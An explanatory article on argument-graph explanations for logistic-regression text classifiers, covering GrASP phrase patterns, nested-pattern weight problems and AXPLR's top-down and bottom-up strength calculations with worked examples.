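# Argumentation-based explanations for text classifiers, and why phrases can explain more than single words

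## What does it mean to explain a text classifier by arguments?

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into fixed categories. Email services use one to filter out spam, and a company may use one to separate positive customer reviews from negative ones. Explaining a classifier by arguments means treating each piece of evidence it finds in a text as an argument for or against a category, marking which arguments support or attack one another, and using these relations to work out why the classifier assigned the text to one category over the others. The classifier comes from statistics, while the arguments come from computational argumentation, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how the arguments in a dispute, and the relations between them, determine its outcome.

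### Sorting texts by adding up evidence

Spam detection and review sentiment are binary tasks, in which every text receives one of two classes (spam or not spam, positive or negative). The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes several ways to build a program for such a task. A person can write rules by hand, such as one that labels a review positive if it contains "love" without "don't" in front. Such rules break easily when the data change, and they are hard to write when words alter each other's meaning. One can also ask a large language model for a label, though the model may be unable to explain its choice. The most common way is supervised learning, in which people label a collection of texts and an algorithm works out which features go with which label.

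Logistic regression is one of the simplest algorithms of this kind. It describes a text x by a list of numbers f₁, f₂, … (the features), multiplies each by a learned weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

P(y = 1 | x) = sigmoid(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here y = 1 stands for one of the two classes, say "positive". A feature with a positive weight is evidence for that class, and one with a negative weight is evidence against it. The constant b, called the bias or intercept, is the value of the sum before any features are added. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at z = 0, so the classifier predicts "positive" when the sum is above zero and "negative" when it is below.

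Jurafsky and Martin work through a film review that begins by calling the film hokey and ends with the critic wanting to dance. They use six features, with weights chosen for illustration.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | +7.50 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.00 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | +1.50 |
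| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | +2.93 |
| Constant | | | +0.10 |
| Sum | | | +0.83 |

Since sigmoid(0.83) is about 0.70, the program labels the review positive with a probability of 70%. The total is small because about 12 points of evidence favour "positive" and 11.2 points oppose it. If the critic had left out a single positive word, the sum would have fallen by 2.5 and the probability to roughly 16%.

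### What counts as an explanation

The table holds two kinds of explanation. The column of weights is the same for every review, so it is a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general. The column of contributions is specific to this review, so it is a local explanation, which describes a single prediction. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) illustrates the distinction with a decision tree, a model that asks a chain of yes-or-no questions. The whole tree is the global explanation, and the path that one input takes through it is the local one. Global explanations quickly become unwieldy. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* points out that nobody takes in a regression with hundreds of features as a whole, even though each weight is readable on its own. Argument-based explanations of text classifiers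 are mostly local.

Local explanations come in a handful of common forms:

- Highlighted words are snippets of the text that justify the label, much as a reader might underline them.
- Scores give each word or feature a number for its share in the prediction. Two well-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex one in the neighbourhood of a single text, and Shapley values, which divide the prediction among the features by a rule of fair shares.
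- Rules name a few conditions that hold the prediction fixed however much the rest of the input changes.
- Similar examples are the training texts that most resemble the one in question.
- Counterfactuals name a change to the text that would flip the label, such as deleting one positive word from the film review.

Schlegel, Mendez-Guzman and Batista-Navarro (2022), in *Towards Human-Centred Explainability Benchmarks For Text Classification*, note that researchers have reached little consensus on how to judge any of these. Part of the trouble is that people want two different things from an explanation. It should be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible, meaning that it agrees with human judgement and so convinces the reader.

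An explanation can be faithful without being plausible, and vice versa. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a path through a decision tree fifteen questions deep, which records exactly what the model did but which hardly anyone could follow. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a text generator that learns from explanations people have written. It produces sentences that sound like good reasons, but there is no guarantee that those reasons had anything to do with the prediction. They think mistaking plausibility for faithfulness can do harm. For example, a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, may be worse off than a judge who sees no explanation.

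Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system whose explanations are useful but not faithful. It highlights random content words when its prediction is right and random punctuation marks when its prediction is wrong. Users learn to trust the predictions with the nicer-looking highlights and so make better decisions, even though the highlights have no connection to what the model computed. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. That seems too strong for a model as small as logistic regression, where a person can redo the calculation by hand. But they are right that people liking an explanation is evidence only that it is plausible.

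Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because almost any explanation simplifies and so fails in some cases. Researchers have not settled how to measure it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and must rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions vary across tasks and models. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that language models' explanations of their own answers tend towards plausibility, and suggests that training on human feedback may be one cause. Logistic regression is a much easier case, because the full list of contributions accounts exactly for the sum. The difficulty is turning that list into something a person would accept as a reason.

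### Graphs of arguments

The other half of the idea goes back to *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which ignores the content of arguments and considers only which arguments attack which. The arguments form a graph, with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. In Dung's account, a set of arguments is defensible if no member attacks another and the set attacks every outside argument that attacks it.

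*A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics* (Caminada, 2008) gives an example with three arguments. The first is that Ralph will go fishing because it is Sunday. The second attacks the first by saying that it is Mother's Day, so Ralph will visit his parents instead. The third attacks the second by saying that it is a leap year, and his parents are away on holiday in leap years. Nothing attacks the holiday argument, so we accept it and reject the Mother's Day argument. The Sunday argument then has no surviving attacker, so we conclude that Ralph will go fishing. Counting the Sunday argument's attackers would give the wrong answer, because an attacker matters only if it survives attack itself.

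Dung's graphs sort arguments into only two levels, accepted and not accepted. Cayrol and Lagasquie-Schiex (2011), in *Graduality in Argumentation*, aim to distinguish more levels by giving arguments graded values that depend on their interactions. In other work they added a second kind of arrow, for support. Later versions of the graphs also give each argument a starting score. Čyras, Rago and colleagues (2021), in *Argumentative XAI*, survey these extensions and how researchers have used them to explain AI systems.

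The result of these additions is called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF), or here simply an argument graph. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) define it as a finite set of arguments, an attack relation, a support relation, and a function that gives each argument a base score, which is its strength before other arguments affect it. A further rule, called a gradual semantics, then computes each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its supporters and attackers.

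The simplest such rule appears in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025):

strength = base score + strengths of supporters − strengths of attackers

If the arrows never form a cycle, we can calculate strengths by starting with the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, whose strength is just their base score, and then following the arrows. If all three of Ralph's arguments have a base score of 1, the holiday argument has a strength of 1, the Mother's Day argument 1 − 1 = 0, and the Sunday argument 1 − 0 = 1. This matches the result from Dung's method. If his parents' holiday plans are uncertain and the holiday argument has a base score of only 0.4, the Mother's Day argument has a strength of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and the Sunday argument 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Fishing is now doubtful, which a scheme that only accepts or rejects arguments cannot express.

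Other rules can give a different score for the same arguments. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, take a small debate about climate policy. The claim that a carbon tax reduces emissions has a base score of 0.7. An objection about costs to households and firms, with a score of 0.6, attacks it, and the point that the revenue could pay for renewable energy, with a score of 0.8, supports it. The additive rule gives 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.9. Alfano and colleagues use Quadratic Energy, which changes the base score less. It takes the same difference, 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, shrinks it to 0.2² / (1 + 0.2²), or about 0.04, and moves the base score that fraction of the way towards 1, which gives 0.712. The DF-QuAD rule, which Freedman and colleagues use, moves the base score the full 0.2 of the way, which gives 0.76.

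The rules differ more when scores are extreme. According to *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026), a single attacker with a score near 1 reduces its target's score almost to zero under DF-QuAD, whatever the target's base score. Under the Euler-based rule, a target that starts near 0 or 1 barely moves. So it makes little sense to ask how strong an argument is without naming the rule. In a debate about taxes, the choice of rule is partly a matter of taste. With a classifier, we can check the rule against the number the classifier has already produced, and a rule that fails to reproduce that number misdescribes the classifier.

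### Where the two ideas meet

In the film review, three positive words count towards one class, two negative words count towards the other, and the outcome depends on the balance. Čyras and colleagues observe that scoring methods in general can be considered argumentative in this loose sense, since they link inputs to an output by weighted positive and negative relations. Logistic regression can be read as argumentative in a stricter sense. The verdict "positive" is treated as an argument whose base score is the constant, 0.1. Every feature with a positive contribution supports it and every feature with a negative contribution attacks it, each with the size of its contribution as its base score. The additive rule then gives the verdict a strength of 0.83, the same sum that the classifier computed.

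Every arrow in this graph runs from a feature to the verdict and none connects two features, so the graph shows nothing that the table doesn't. A graph becomes useful when several features match the same words. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use the example "There is nothing delicious in this dinner." A feature that matches any positive word will match "delicious" and count in favour of the restaurant. Another feature may match "nothing" followed closely by a positive word. It will match "nothing delicious" and, if the classifier has learned sensible weights, count against the restaurant. A human reader would hardly call these two separate facts about the dinner, since the phrase contains "delicious" and shows that it is negated. A list of scores cannot show that relation, but an argument graph can, with an arrow between the two features. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's method, AXPLR, draws such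 arrows for logistic regression over learned phrase patterns.

Logistic regression only adds up the contributions of its features, and no feature in that sum attacks another. The designer of the explanation draws the arrows as an interpretation of the sum. They may make the explanation easier to believe, but they may still be wrong.

### Arguments in the text and arguments about the text

Argument mining is a different task, though it also works on text. It aims to find the arguments that a text itself makes. Alfano and colleagues break the work into four steps: cut the document into segments, label each segment (as a claim or a premise, for example), decide which segments bear on which others, and decide whether each link is support or attack. The carbon-tax graph was made this way, and its three arguments are things that the greens and the conservatives said.

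The arguments in the classifier's graph are about how to label a text, even when the text itself argues nothing. For example, the diner who writes "There is nothing delicious in this dinner" is only reporting a disappointment. Similarly, in a spam message that offers a free prize, the word "free" may be a strong argument for the label "spam", although the sender did not mean to argue for that label.

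A mined graph is wrong if it misrepresents what the speakers meant, and a careful reader of the debate can catch the error. Checking a classifier's graph requires looking at the classifier. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, an exclamation mark has a weight of +2.0, so for that model it is an argument that the critic liked the film. A graph that left it out because no critic would offer it as a reason would be less faithful to the model.

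## How are phrase patterns learned, and why does ranking them by weight mislead?

Jurafsky and Martin picked the six features of their film review by hand, but the classifiers that AXPLR explains get theirs from GrASP (GReedy Augmented Sequential Patterns). This algorithm searches labelled texts for short word patterns that occur more often in one class than in the other. Many of these patterns overlap. For example, any text that matches "nothing followed closely by a positive word" also matches "nothing". The overlap makes a single pattern's weight hard to interpret, so ranking patterns by weight can lead to the wrong explanation for a prediction.

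### How GrASP builds a pattern

In *GrASP*, Shnarch, Levy and colleagues (2017) wanted to find sentences that make a claim about a debated topic, such as "Opponents often argue that the open primary is unconstitutional" and "Prof. Smith suggested that affirmative action devalues the accomplishments of the chosen". These sentences have few words in common, but both contain a speaker, a verb of stating, the word "that", the topic, and a word expressing judgement. GrASP takes two sets of texts, one with the phenomenon of interest and one without it, and searches for shared structures of this kind.

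It begins by attaching attributes to every word. The first public version of the program, which Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues (2022), in *GrASP*, describe, has seven kinds built in:

- the word itself, in lower case
- its lemma, or dictionary form ("return" for "returned")
- its part of speech
- its grammatical role, such as the object of a verb
- the type of name it belongs to, if any, such as a person or a place
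- its hypernyms, which are the broader categories it falls under in WordNet, a database of English word meanings
- its sentiment, if it appears on a list of positive and negative words

The program climbs at most three levels up WordNet, because the categories above that (such as "entity") are too abstract to be of use to a reader. The documentation by Lertvittayakumjorn, Choshen and colleagues, in *GReedy Augmented Sequential Patterns*, shows the attributes for a complaint about the worst restaurant the writer had ever eaten at. Some of them are:

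| Word | Part of speech | Sentiment | A type of |
|---|---|---|---|
| worst | adjective | negative | worst |
| restaurant | noun | none | building, structure, artifact |
| misfortune | noun | negative | fortune, condition, state |
| eating | verb | none | corroding, damaging, changing |

In the last row, the program mistakenly assigned "eat" the sense in which acid eats metal. Automatic tools supply these attributes, so their errors can end up in the patterns.

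A collection of texts yields far more attributes than GrASP could combine, so GrASP next chooses an alphabet, a limited set of attributes from which to build patterns. It discards attributes that occur in fewer than 0.5% of the texts and ranks the rest by information gain. This measures how much our uncertainty about a text's label falls, on average, once we know whether the text contains the attribute. If half the texts are positive, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. A word that occurs in 10% of the texts, 70% of which are positive, then has an information gain of about 0.013 bits. A phrase that occurs in only 0.2% of the texts has a gain of about 0.002 bits, even if all of those texts are positive. Information gain therefore favours common attributes, even when rarer ones are more reliable clues to the label.

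Shnarch and colleagues kept the 100 best attributes as patterns of length one. GrASP then lengthens its patterns in rounds. It can add an attribute as a new word to the right, so that "nothing" becomes "nothing, then a positive word", or add one to the last word, so that "that" becomes "that, used as a preposition". With 100 patterns, 100 attributes and two ways to combine them, a round produces up to 20,000 candidates. GrASP ranks these with the existing patterns, keeps the best 100, and stops when patterns reach five attributes.

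The search is greedy, meaning it keeps whatever looks best in each round and does not go back. Trying every sequence of five attributes from an alphabet of 100 would require testing 10 billion candidates. However, the greedy search may miss a good long pattern if its beginning looks unpromising.

GrASP also removes near-duplicates as it goes down each ranking, because otherwise the top 100 could fill up with variants of one good pattern. It drops a candidate if its normalised mutual information with a pattern already chosen exceeds 0.5. This measure is 0 when knowing whether one pattern matches a text doesn't help predict whether the other does, and 1 when it allows a perfect prediction.

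In the original version, all parts of a pattern must occur in the right order within a window of ten words. The public version can instead limit the number of extra words between the parts, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni allow two. They use an alphabet of 200 attributes and extract 100 patterns for a set of text messages (spam or not), 100 for a set of Amazon clothing reviews (positive or negative), and 200 for a set of hotel reviews (genuine or fake).

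GrASP identifies which class each pattern indicates, but a text can match patterns for both classes. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use logistic regression to classify such texts. Each pattern becomes a feature with a value of 1 if the text matches it and 0 if not, so a matched pattern contributes exactly its weight. The classifiers correctly label 97.5% of the text messages, 83.6% of the clothing reviews and 85.3% of the hotel reviews.

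### What a fixed phrase misses

The usual alternative to patterns is n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The 2-gram "nothing delicious" matches only those two words side by side. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's pattern from the dinner example, "nothing" followed closely by a positive word, also matches "Nothing is delicate", where another word comes in between. An n-gram classifier would need a separate feature for every such phrase and could learn weights only for phrases in its training texts. The pattern also matches positive words that never followed "nothing" in training, as long as they are on the sentiment list.

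Patterns can capture similarities that are hard to put into words. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found one made up of a positive word, a determiner such as "a" or "the", and a proper noun, in close succession. It matches spam messages that announce the award of "a SiPix Digital Camera", the chance to "WIN a FREE Bluetooth Headset", and a free offer from "The Mobile Update". The messages share few words, but all of them involve a branded reward. The program translates each pattern into plain English, so a person checking why the filter blocked a message can read it.

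Shnarch and colleagues tested whether the sequences help find claims. They used 547 Wikipedia articles on 58 debatable topics, in which people had marked the claims. Only 2.5% of the articles' about 80,500 sentences contained a claim. For each topic, the researchers trained a classifier on the other 57, ranked the topic's sentences by the classifier's score, and counted how many of the top five contained claims.

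| Features | Share of the top five that were claims |
|---|---|
| Single words | 13.8% |
| Runs of consecutive function words and parts of speech | 21.4% |
| GrASP's alphabet only, with no sequences | 30.0% |
| GrASP's full patterns | 41.7% |

Word order and closeness both mattered. The score fell by 7.6 points when the parts of a pattern could match in any order, and by 10.3 points when they could be any distance apart. But sequences did not help as much on every task. In finding sentences that cite a study as evidence, the full patterns scored 35.4% and the alphabet alone 30.5%. Among the top twenty sentences, the full patterns scored 20.0% and the alphabet 21.1%. Much of GrASP's advantage over plain words comes from the attributes, and the sequences add most for the highest-ranked sentences.

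Flexible patterns can also produce false matches. The pattern for "nothing" followed by a positive word matches "There was nothing wrong, great fit" because it allows the two items between "nothing" and "great" (the word "wrong" and the comma). A customer's praise then counts as a complaint. The 2-gram "nothing great" would not match this sentence.

### Patterns inside patterns

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call one pattern more specific than another if every text that matches the first also matches the second, but not the other way round. For example, "nothing followed by a positive word" is more specific than both "nothing" and "a positive word". Any text that matches it contains both, but a text can contain a positive word without "nothing" in front of it. We call such patterns nested.

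GrASP almost always produces nested patterns, because each round adds a condition to an existing pattern. Every text that matches the longer pattern therefore also matches the shorter one. GrASP can keep both because it ranks old and new patterns together. Nesting also occurs in simpler classifiers that use both single words and 2-grams, where "nothing" and "nothing better" are separate features.

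Nesting is common in the classifiers that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained. They counted the direct links between the patterns that match a text, leaving out any link that passes through a third matched pattern.

| Texts | Patterns matched per text | Direct links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Clothing reviews | 15.1 | 12.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 18.4 | 8.2 |

Text messages varied widely around their average. Messages that the filter correctly let through matched fewer than six patterns, with about four links, while those it correctly flagged as spam matched 35, with 41 links. People are most likely to want explanations for these spam messages, whose patterns are also the most interconnected.

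### What nesting does to the weights

Suppose the word "sausages" occurs only after "hot" in a set of restaurant reviews used for training. The patterns "sausages" and "hot sausages" then match exactly the same reviews, so the classifier always adds both weights or neither. The two weights therefore affect its predictions on these reviews only through their sum. If a sum of 0.5 fits the data best, weights of 0.5 and 0 fit as well as 0.25 and 0.25, or 3 and −2.5.

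Kempe and Rosenberg (2019), in *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net*, describe the same problem in ordinary linear regression. In their example, a model has learned to multiply its only feature by 4 before a second feature is added that always equals the first. Weights of 4 and 0 give the same predictions as 2 and 2, or 10 and −6, so these pairs cannot be distinguished using more data of the same kind.

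What decides is usually a penalty. Training algorithms often add a charge for large weights, to stop the model from fitting accidents of the training data. A common choice is the sum of the squared weights, known as a ridge or L2 penalty. For two weights it can be rewritten as

w₁² + w₂² = (w₁ + w₂)² / 2 + (w₁ − w₂)² / 2

For any given sum, the first term on the right is fixed. The second is smallest when the weights are equal, so minimising the penalty splits the total in half. With a total of 4, the penalty is 16 for weights of 4 and 0, 136 for 10 and −6, and only 8 for 2 and 2. Kremers (2024), in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*, contrasts this with the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights. The lasso penalty is 4 whether the weights are 4 and 0 or 2 and 2, so it leaves the split undetermined.

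Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni mention a penalty but don't name it. Their code page lists the software library scikit-learn, and its documentation gives the squared penalty as the default for *LogisticRegression*. So the classifiers in their experiments probably split shared weight evenly.

With an even split, "sausages" and "hot sausages" would get 0.25 each. An unrelated pattern with a weight of 0.4 would then rank above both, although together they contribute 0.5. A new review that mentions cold sausages would also get half the 0.5, although the training texts gave no evidence about sausages that aren't hot.

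GrASP's filter for near-duplicates should catch this extreme case, because patterns that always match together have a normalised mutual information of 1. But patterns can overlap a great deal and still pass the filter. If one pattern matches 20% of texts and a more specific one matches half of those, their mutual information divided by the average of their two entropies (the uncertainty about whether each one matches) is about 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 keeps both.

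When some texts match only one of two nested patterns, the data determine a separate weight for each, but the weight of the more specific pattern no longer measures what the phrase is worth as evidence. Suppose "good" adds 1.2 to a review's score, but reviews with the lukewarm "pretty good" should score only 0.5. A text with "pretty good" also matches "good", which adds 1.2, so the classifier must give "pretty good" a weight of −0.7 to bring the total down to 0.5. A list of weights would then present "pretty good" as evidence that the customer was unhappy, even though the phrase is mild evidence of the opposite and its negative weight only corrects the score for "good".

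Statisticians know this as a general problem with correlated features. *HDS6 penalized regression*, a set of University of Helsinki course notes, explains that a large negative weight on one variable can cancel a similarly large positive weight on a correlated one. A squared penalty discourages pairs of very large weights, since both weights add to it, but the correction for "pretty good" remains because the predictions depend on it.

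### The hot sausages sentence

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni illustrate the trouble with the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant." They made up the weights for the purpose. Four patterns match:

| Pattern | Words it matches | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A positive word | better | +1.2 |
| "hot" followed closely by "sausages" | hot sausages | +0.5 |
| "nothing" | nothing | −0.4 |
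| "nothing" followed closely by a positive word | nothing better | −0.9 |
| Constant | | −0.1 |
| Sum | | +0.3 |

Since sigmoid(0.3) is about 0.574, the classifier labels the review positive, though without much confidence.

The simplest explanation of this prediction is what Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the flat logistic regression explanation, or flat explanation for short. It ranks the matched patterns by how much each contributes to the predicted class and shows the top few, along with the words they match. For a negative prediction, the signs are reversed so that the strongest evidence for "negative" comes first. Here the order is the same as in the table. If the explanation shows only one pattern, it is the word "better", with a score of 1.2.

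But "better" also completes the pattern "nothing better" in this sentence, which takes 0.9 away from its 1.2. Adding the −0.4 for "nothing" brings the total for the three patterns to −0.1, slightly against the prediction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that the real reason for the positive label is "hot sausages", which the flat explanation ranks second and which nothing else in the sentence overrides.

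We can check this by deleting words and redoing the sum, assuming that no other word in the sentence counts as positive.

| Deleted words | Sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.3 | 57.4% |
| better | 0.0 | 50.0% |
| hot sausages | −0.2 | 45.0% |
| nothing | +1.6 | 83.2% |

Deleting "better" removes two patterns, so the sum falls by 0.3, a quarter of what the flat explanation suggests, and the review is left exactly on the border between the classes. Deleting "hot sausages" lowers the sum by 0.5 and changes the label to negative. The test supports Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's conclusion by a modest margin. However, "better" still contributes something as long as "nothing" stays in the sentence.

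Every number in the flat explanation is correct, and a reader who saw all four patterns could notice that two of them share the word "better" and work out the rest. But the list must be cut short for a spam message that matches 35 patterns, and cutting by weight can easily keep a general pattern while dropping the specific one that cancels it.

One could instead remove the nesting before training. The GrASP library has a function that deletes a specific pattern when a more general one is present, either always or only when the specific pattern scores lower on a chosen measure. This would simplify the list of reasons, but the classifier would lose its only way of handling negation. With the weights above, "There is nothing delicious in this dinner" gets −0.9 − 0.4 + 1.2 − 0.1 = −0.2, and the classifier correctly calls it negative. Without the specific pattern, the sum is +0.7, and the classifier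 wrongly calls it positive. Retraining would change the other weights somewhat, but no single weight for "positive word" can suit both "delicious" and "nothing delicious".

It therefore makes sense to keep the nested patterns and change the explanation, as AXPLR does with its argument graph.

### Right for a questionable reason

"There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant" is high praise, and "nothing better than" is the strongest sign in the sentence that the customer was happy. Yet the classifier treats that phrase as weak evidence against a positive label, and it reaches the right label only because the sentence mentions sausages.

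The two-part pattern "nothing followed by a positive word" matches both the complaint "nothing delicious" and the compliment "nothing better than", so both get the same weight of −0.9. Recognizing the compliment takes a pattern with at least three parts. GrASP allows up to five attributes, so it could in principle learn "nothing, better, than" as a separate pattern, and the logistic regression could then give it a positive weight large enough to offset the −0.9. But the idiom is probably too rare to rank highly by information gain. The greedy search also has to keep "nothing, better" before it can add "than", and the shorter phrase occurs in complaints too ("I expected nothing better").

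"Hot sausages" is a doubtful reason too. Customers who mention the sausages may tend to like the restaurant, or the link may be an accident of the training reviews. GrASP selects patterns that separate the two classes, whether or not they are relevant to the task. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues used it to find patterns that separate online discussion posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and other religious topics. They judged 40 of the 133 most precise patterns to be irrelevant, including people's names such as "keith" and generic words such as "cheers". They then trained one neural network without the posts that matched those 40 patterns and another on an equally large sample of the original posts. The first network was more accurate on a different collection of religious texts (72.5% against 67.4%) and about as accurate on the original collection (80% against 81%).

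A better explanation cannot fix the classifier's mistakes. If it accurately reports that "nothing better" cancelled "better" and that the mention of sausages decided the result, the reasoning will seem strange to a reader because the classifier has misread the sentence. The flat explanation, which points to the word "better", looks more sensible and could make the reader believe that the classifier understood the compliment. When people rate the two kinds of explanation, one can therefore score lower because it shows a real flaw in the classifier.

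## How are supporting and attacking patterns added up into a prediction?

AXPLR builds an argument graph from the patterns that match a text. It draws arrows between nested patterns, such as "a positive word" and "the word 'nothing' followed by a positive word", and calculates each argument's strength from its weight and the arguments that act on it. The last argument calculated represents the classifier's constant, and its strength gives the classifier's prediction whichever way the arrows between patterns point.

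### When one pattern is more specific than another

The more specific of two nested patterns matches only some of the texts that the other one matches. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni consider every possible text, not just the training texts. Even if "sausages" always follows "hot" in the training reviews, "hot sausages" is more specific than "sausages", because someone could write "cold sausages".

A pattern can be more specific than another without being longer. The word "restaurant" is more specific than "a type of building", since GrASP marks every restaurant as a building but not every building is a restaurant. In many pairs, neither pattern is more specific. For example, "nothing" and "a positive word" are both part of the pattern "nothing followed by a positive word", but a text can match either one without the other.

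The relation is transitive. If A is more specific than B, and B is more specific than C, then every text that matches A also matches B and therefore C. Some text matches B but not A, and that text also matches C, so A is more specific than C. No pattern can be more specific than itself, so a chain of increasingly general patterns never returns to an earlier pattern. Arrows that follow this order therefore can't form a cycle, so we can compute the strengths one after another.

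The idea of settling conflicts by specificity is much older than AXPLR. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, described default reasoning as using general knowledge when no more specific knowledge applies. Wirth and Stolzenburg (2013), in *David Poole's Specificity Revised*, return to one of Poole's examples: birds usually fly, but emus are birds that don't, so we conclude that Edna the emu doesn't fly. García and Simari, in *Defeasible Logic Programming*, use specificity to decide between conflicting arguments, so the programmer doesn't have to rank the rules by hand.

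In these systems, the more specific argument completely defeats the more general one. A logistic regression never discards a pattern, so in AXPLR the phrase "nothing better" can only subtract a certain amount from the contribution of "better". Comparing patterns is also simpler than comparing arguments built from several rules. Poole's relation compares such arguments, and Wirth and Stolzenburg show that it is not transitive.

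### Patterns as arguments

Each pattern that matches the text becomes an argument for one class. The sign of the pattern's weight determines which class it supports, and the absolute value of the weight is its base score. In the hot sausages sentence, "nothing better" has a weight of −0.9, so it is an argument for "negative" with a base score of 0.9.

One more argument, the default argument, represents the constant and supports the class that the classifier would predict if no pattern matched. In the spam filter that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained, the default supports "not spam" with a base score of 5.8, so the classifier gives a message that matches no pattern a 99.7% probability of being harmless. The defaults of their other two classifiers are much weaker. For clothing reviews, the default supports "negative" with a base score of 0.26 (a probability of 56%), and for hotel reviews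 it supports "genuine" with 0.69 (67%).

Argument graphs do not normally assign arguments to classes, and many versions limit the scores. Alfano and colleagues, for example, require base scores and strengths to lie between 0 and 1. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025), which credits Baroni, Rago and Toni with this kind of graph, lets a base score be any real number. AXPLR needs scores without a cap because a classifier's weights have no upper limit. Its base scores start at zero or more, and its strengths can be any number, including negative ones.

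### Drawing the arrows

AXPLR links two patterns if one is more specific than the other and no third matched pattern lies between them. Suppose a classifier has also learned the three-part pattern "nothing, then a positive word, then 'than'". This pattern is more specific than "nothing followed by a positive word", which is more specific than "a positive word". AXPLR links the first pattern to the second and the second to the third, but does not link the first directly to the third.

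An arrow means support when the two arguments it joins favour the same class, and attack when they favour different classes. "Nothing better" and "nothing" both favour "negative", so the arrow between them means support. "Better" favours "positive", so the arrow between it and "nothing better" means attack.

That leaves the direction. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni were sure that nested patterns should affect one another but unsure which should act on which, so they define two graphs:

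- In the top-down graph, specific patterns act on general ones, and the most general patterns act on the default argument.
- In the bottom-up graph, general patterns act on specific ones, and the most specific patterns act on the default argument.

The names refer to drawings with the default argument at the top. A top-down graph has general patterns just below the default argument and more specific ones further down. An argument that acts directly on the default is called a top-level argument.

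Both graphs give the specific pattern a privileged place, though the emu example more obviously matches the top-down one. There, "nothing better" attacks "better", much as the fact that Edna is an emu overrides the rule about birds. In the bottom-up graph, the more general "better" attacks "nothing better", but "nothing better" is the pattern that acts on the default argument, after the general patterns have affected it.

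Reversing the arrows between patterns doesn't change their number, but it changes which patterns are at the top level. Subtracting the links between patterns from all the links in the graphs of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni gives the average number of top-level arguments:

| Texts | Top-down | Bottom-up |
|---|---|---|
| All text messages | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Messages correctly flagged as spam | 8.5 | 20.6 |
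| Clothing reviews | 4.9 | 9.0 |
| Hotel reviews | 13.8 | 13.3 |

In a typical spam message, a few general patterns cover many specific ones, so the bottom-up graph has more than twice as many arguments at the top as the top-down graph. Hotel reviews have fewer links between patterns, so many patterns act directly on the default in both graphs.

### The strength rule

AXPLR computes strengths with a rule that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call the logistic regression semantics. For an argument a, it is

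σ(a) = τ(a) + Σ σ(s) / ν(s) − Σ σ(t) / ν(t)

Here σ is strength and τ is base score. The first sum runs over the supporters s of a, and the second over its attackers t. The term ν(s) is the number of arrows leaving s, including any to the default argument. An argument with two outgoing arrows therefore contributes half its strength to each target.

As before, we calculate the strengths in the order of the arrows. For "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", the top-down graph looks like this:

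| Argument | Class | Base score | What acts on it | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing better" | negative | 0.9 | nothing | 0.9 |
| "hot sausages" | positive | 0.5 | nothing | 0.5 |
| "nothing" | negative | 0.4 | "nothing better" supports it | 0.4 + 0.9/2 = 0.85 |
| "better" | positive | 1.2 | "nothing better" attacks it | 1.2 − 0.9/2 = 0.75 |
| Default | negative | 0.1 | "nothing" supports it; "better" and "hot sausages" attack it | 0.1 + 0.85 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.3 |

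"Nothing better" has two outgoing arrows, so it adds 0.45 to "nothing" and subtracts 0.45 from "better". The default argument starts out supporting "negative" and ends with a strength of −0.3. A negative strength means the evidence is against the class the argument started with, so the prediction is "positive".

In the bottom-up graph, the arrows between patterns run the other way:

| Argument | Class | Base score | What acts on it | Strength |
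|---|---|---|---|---|
| "nothing" | negative | 0.4 | nothing | 0.4 |
| "better" | positive | 1.2 | nothing | 1.2 |
| "hot sausages" | positive | 0.5 | nothing | 0.5 |
| "nothing better" | negative | 0.9 | "nothing" supports it; "better" attacks it | 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1 |
| Default | negative | 0.1 | "nothing better" supports it; "hot sausages" attacks it | 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3 |

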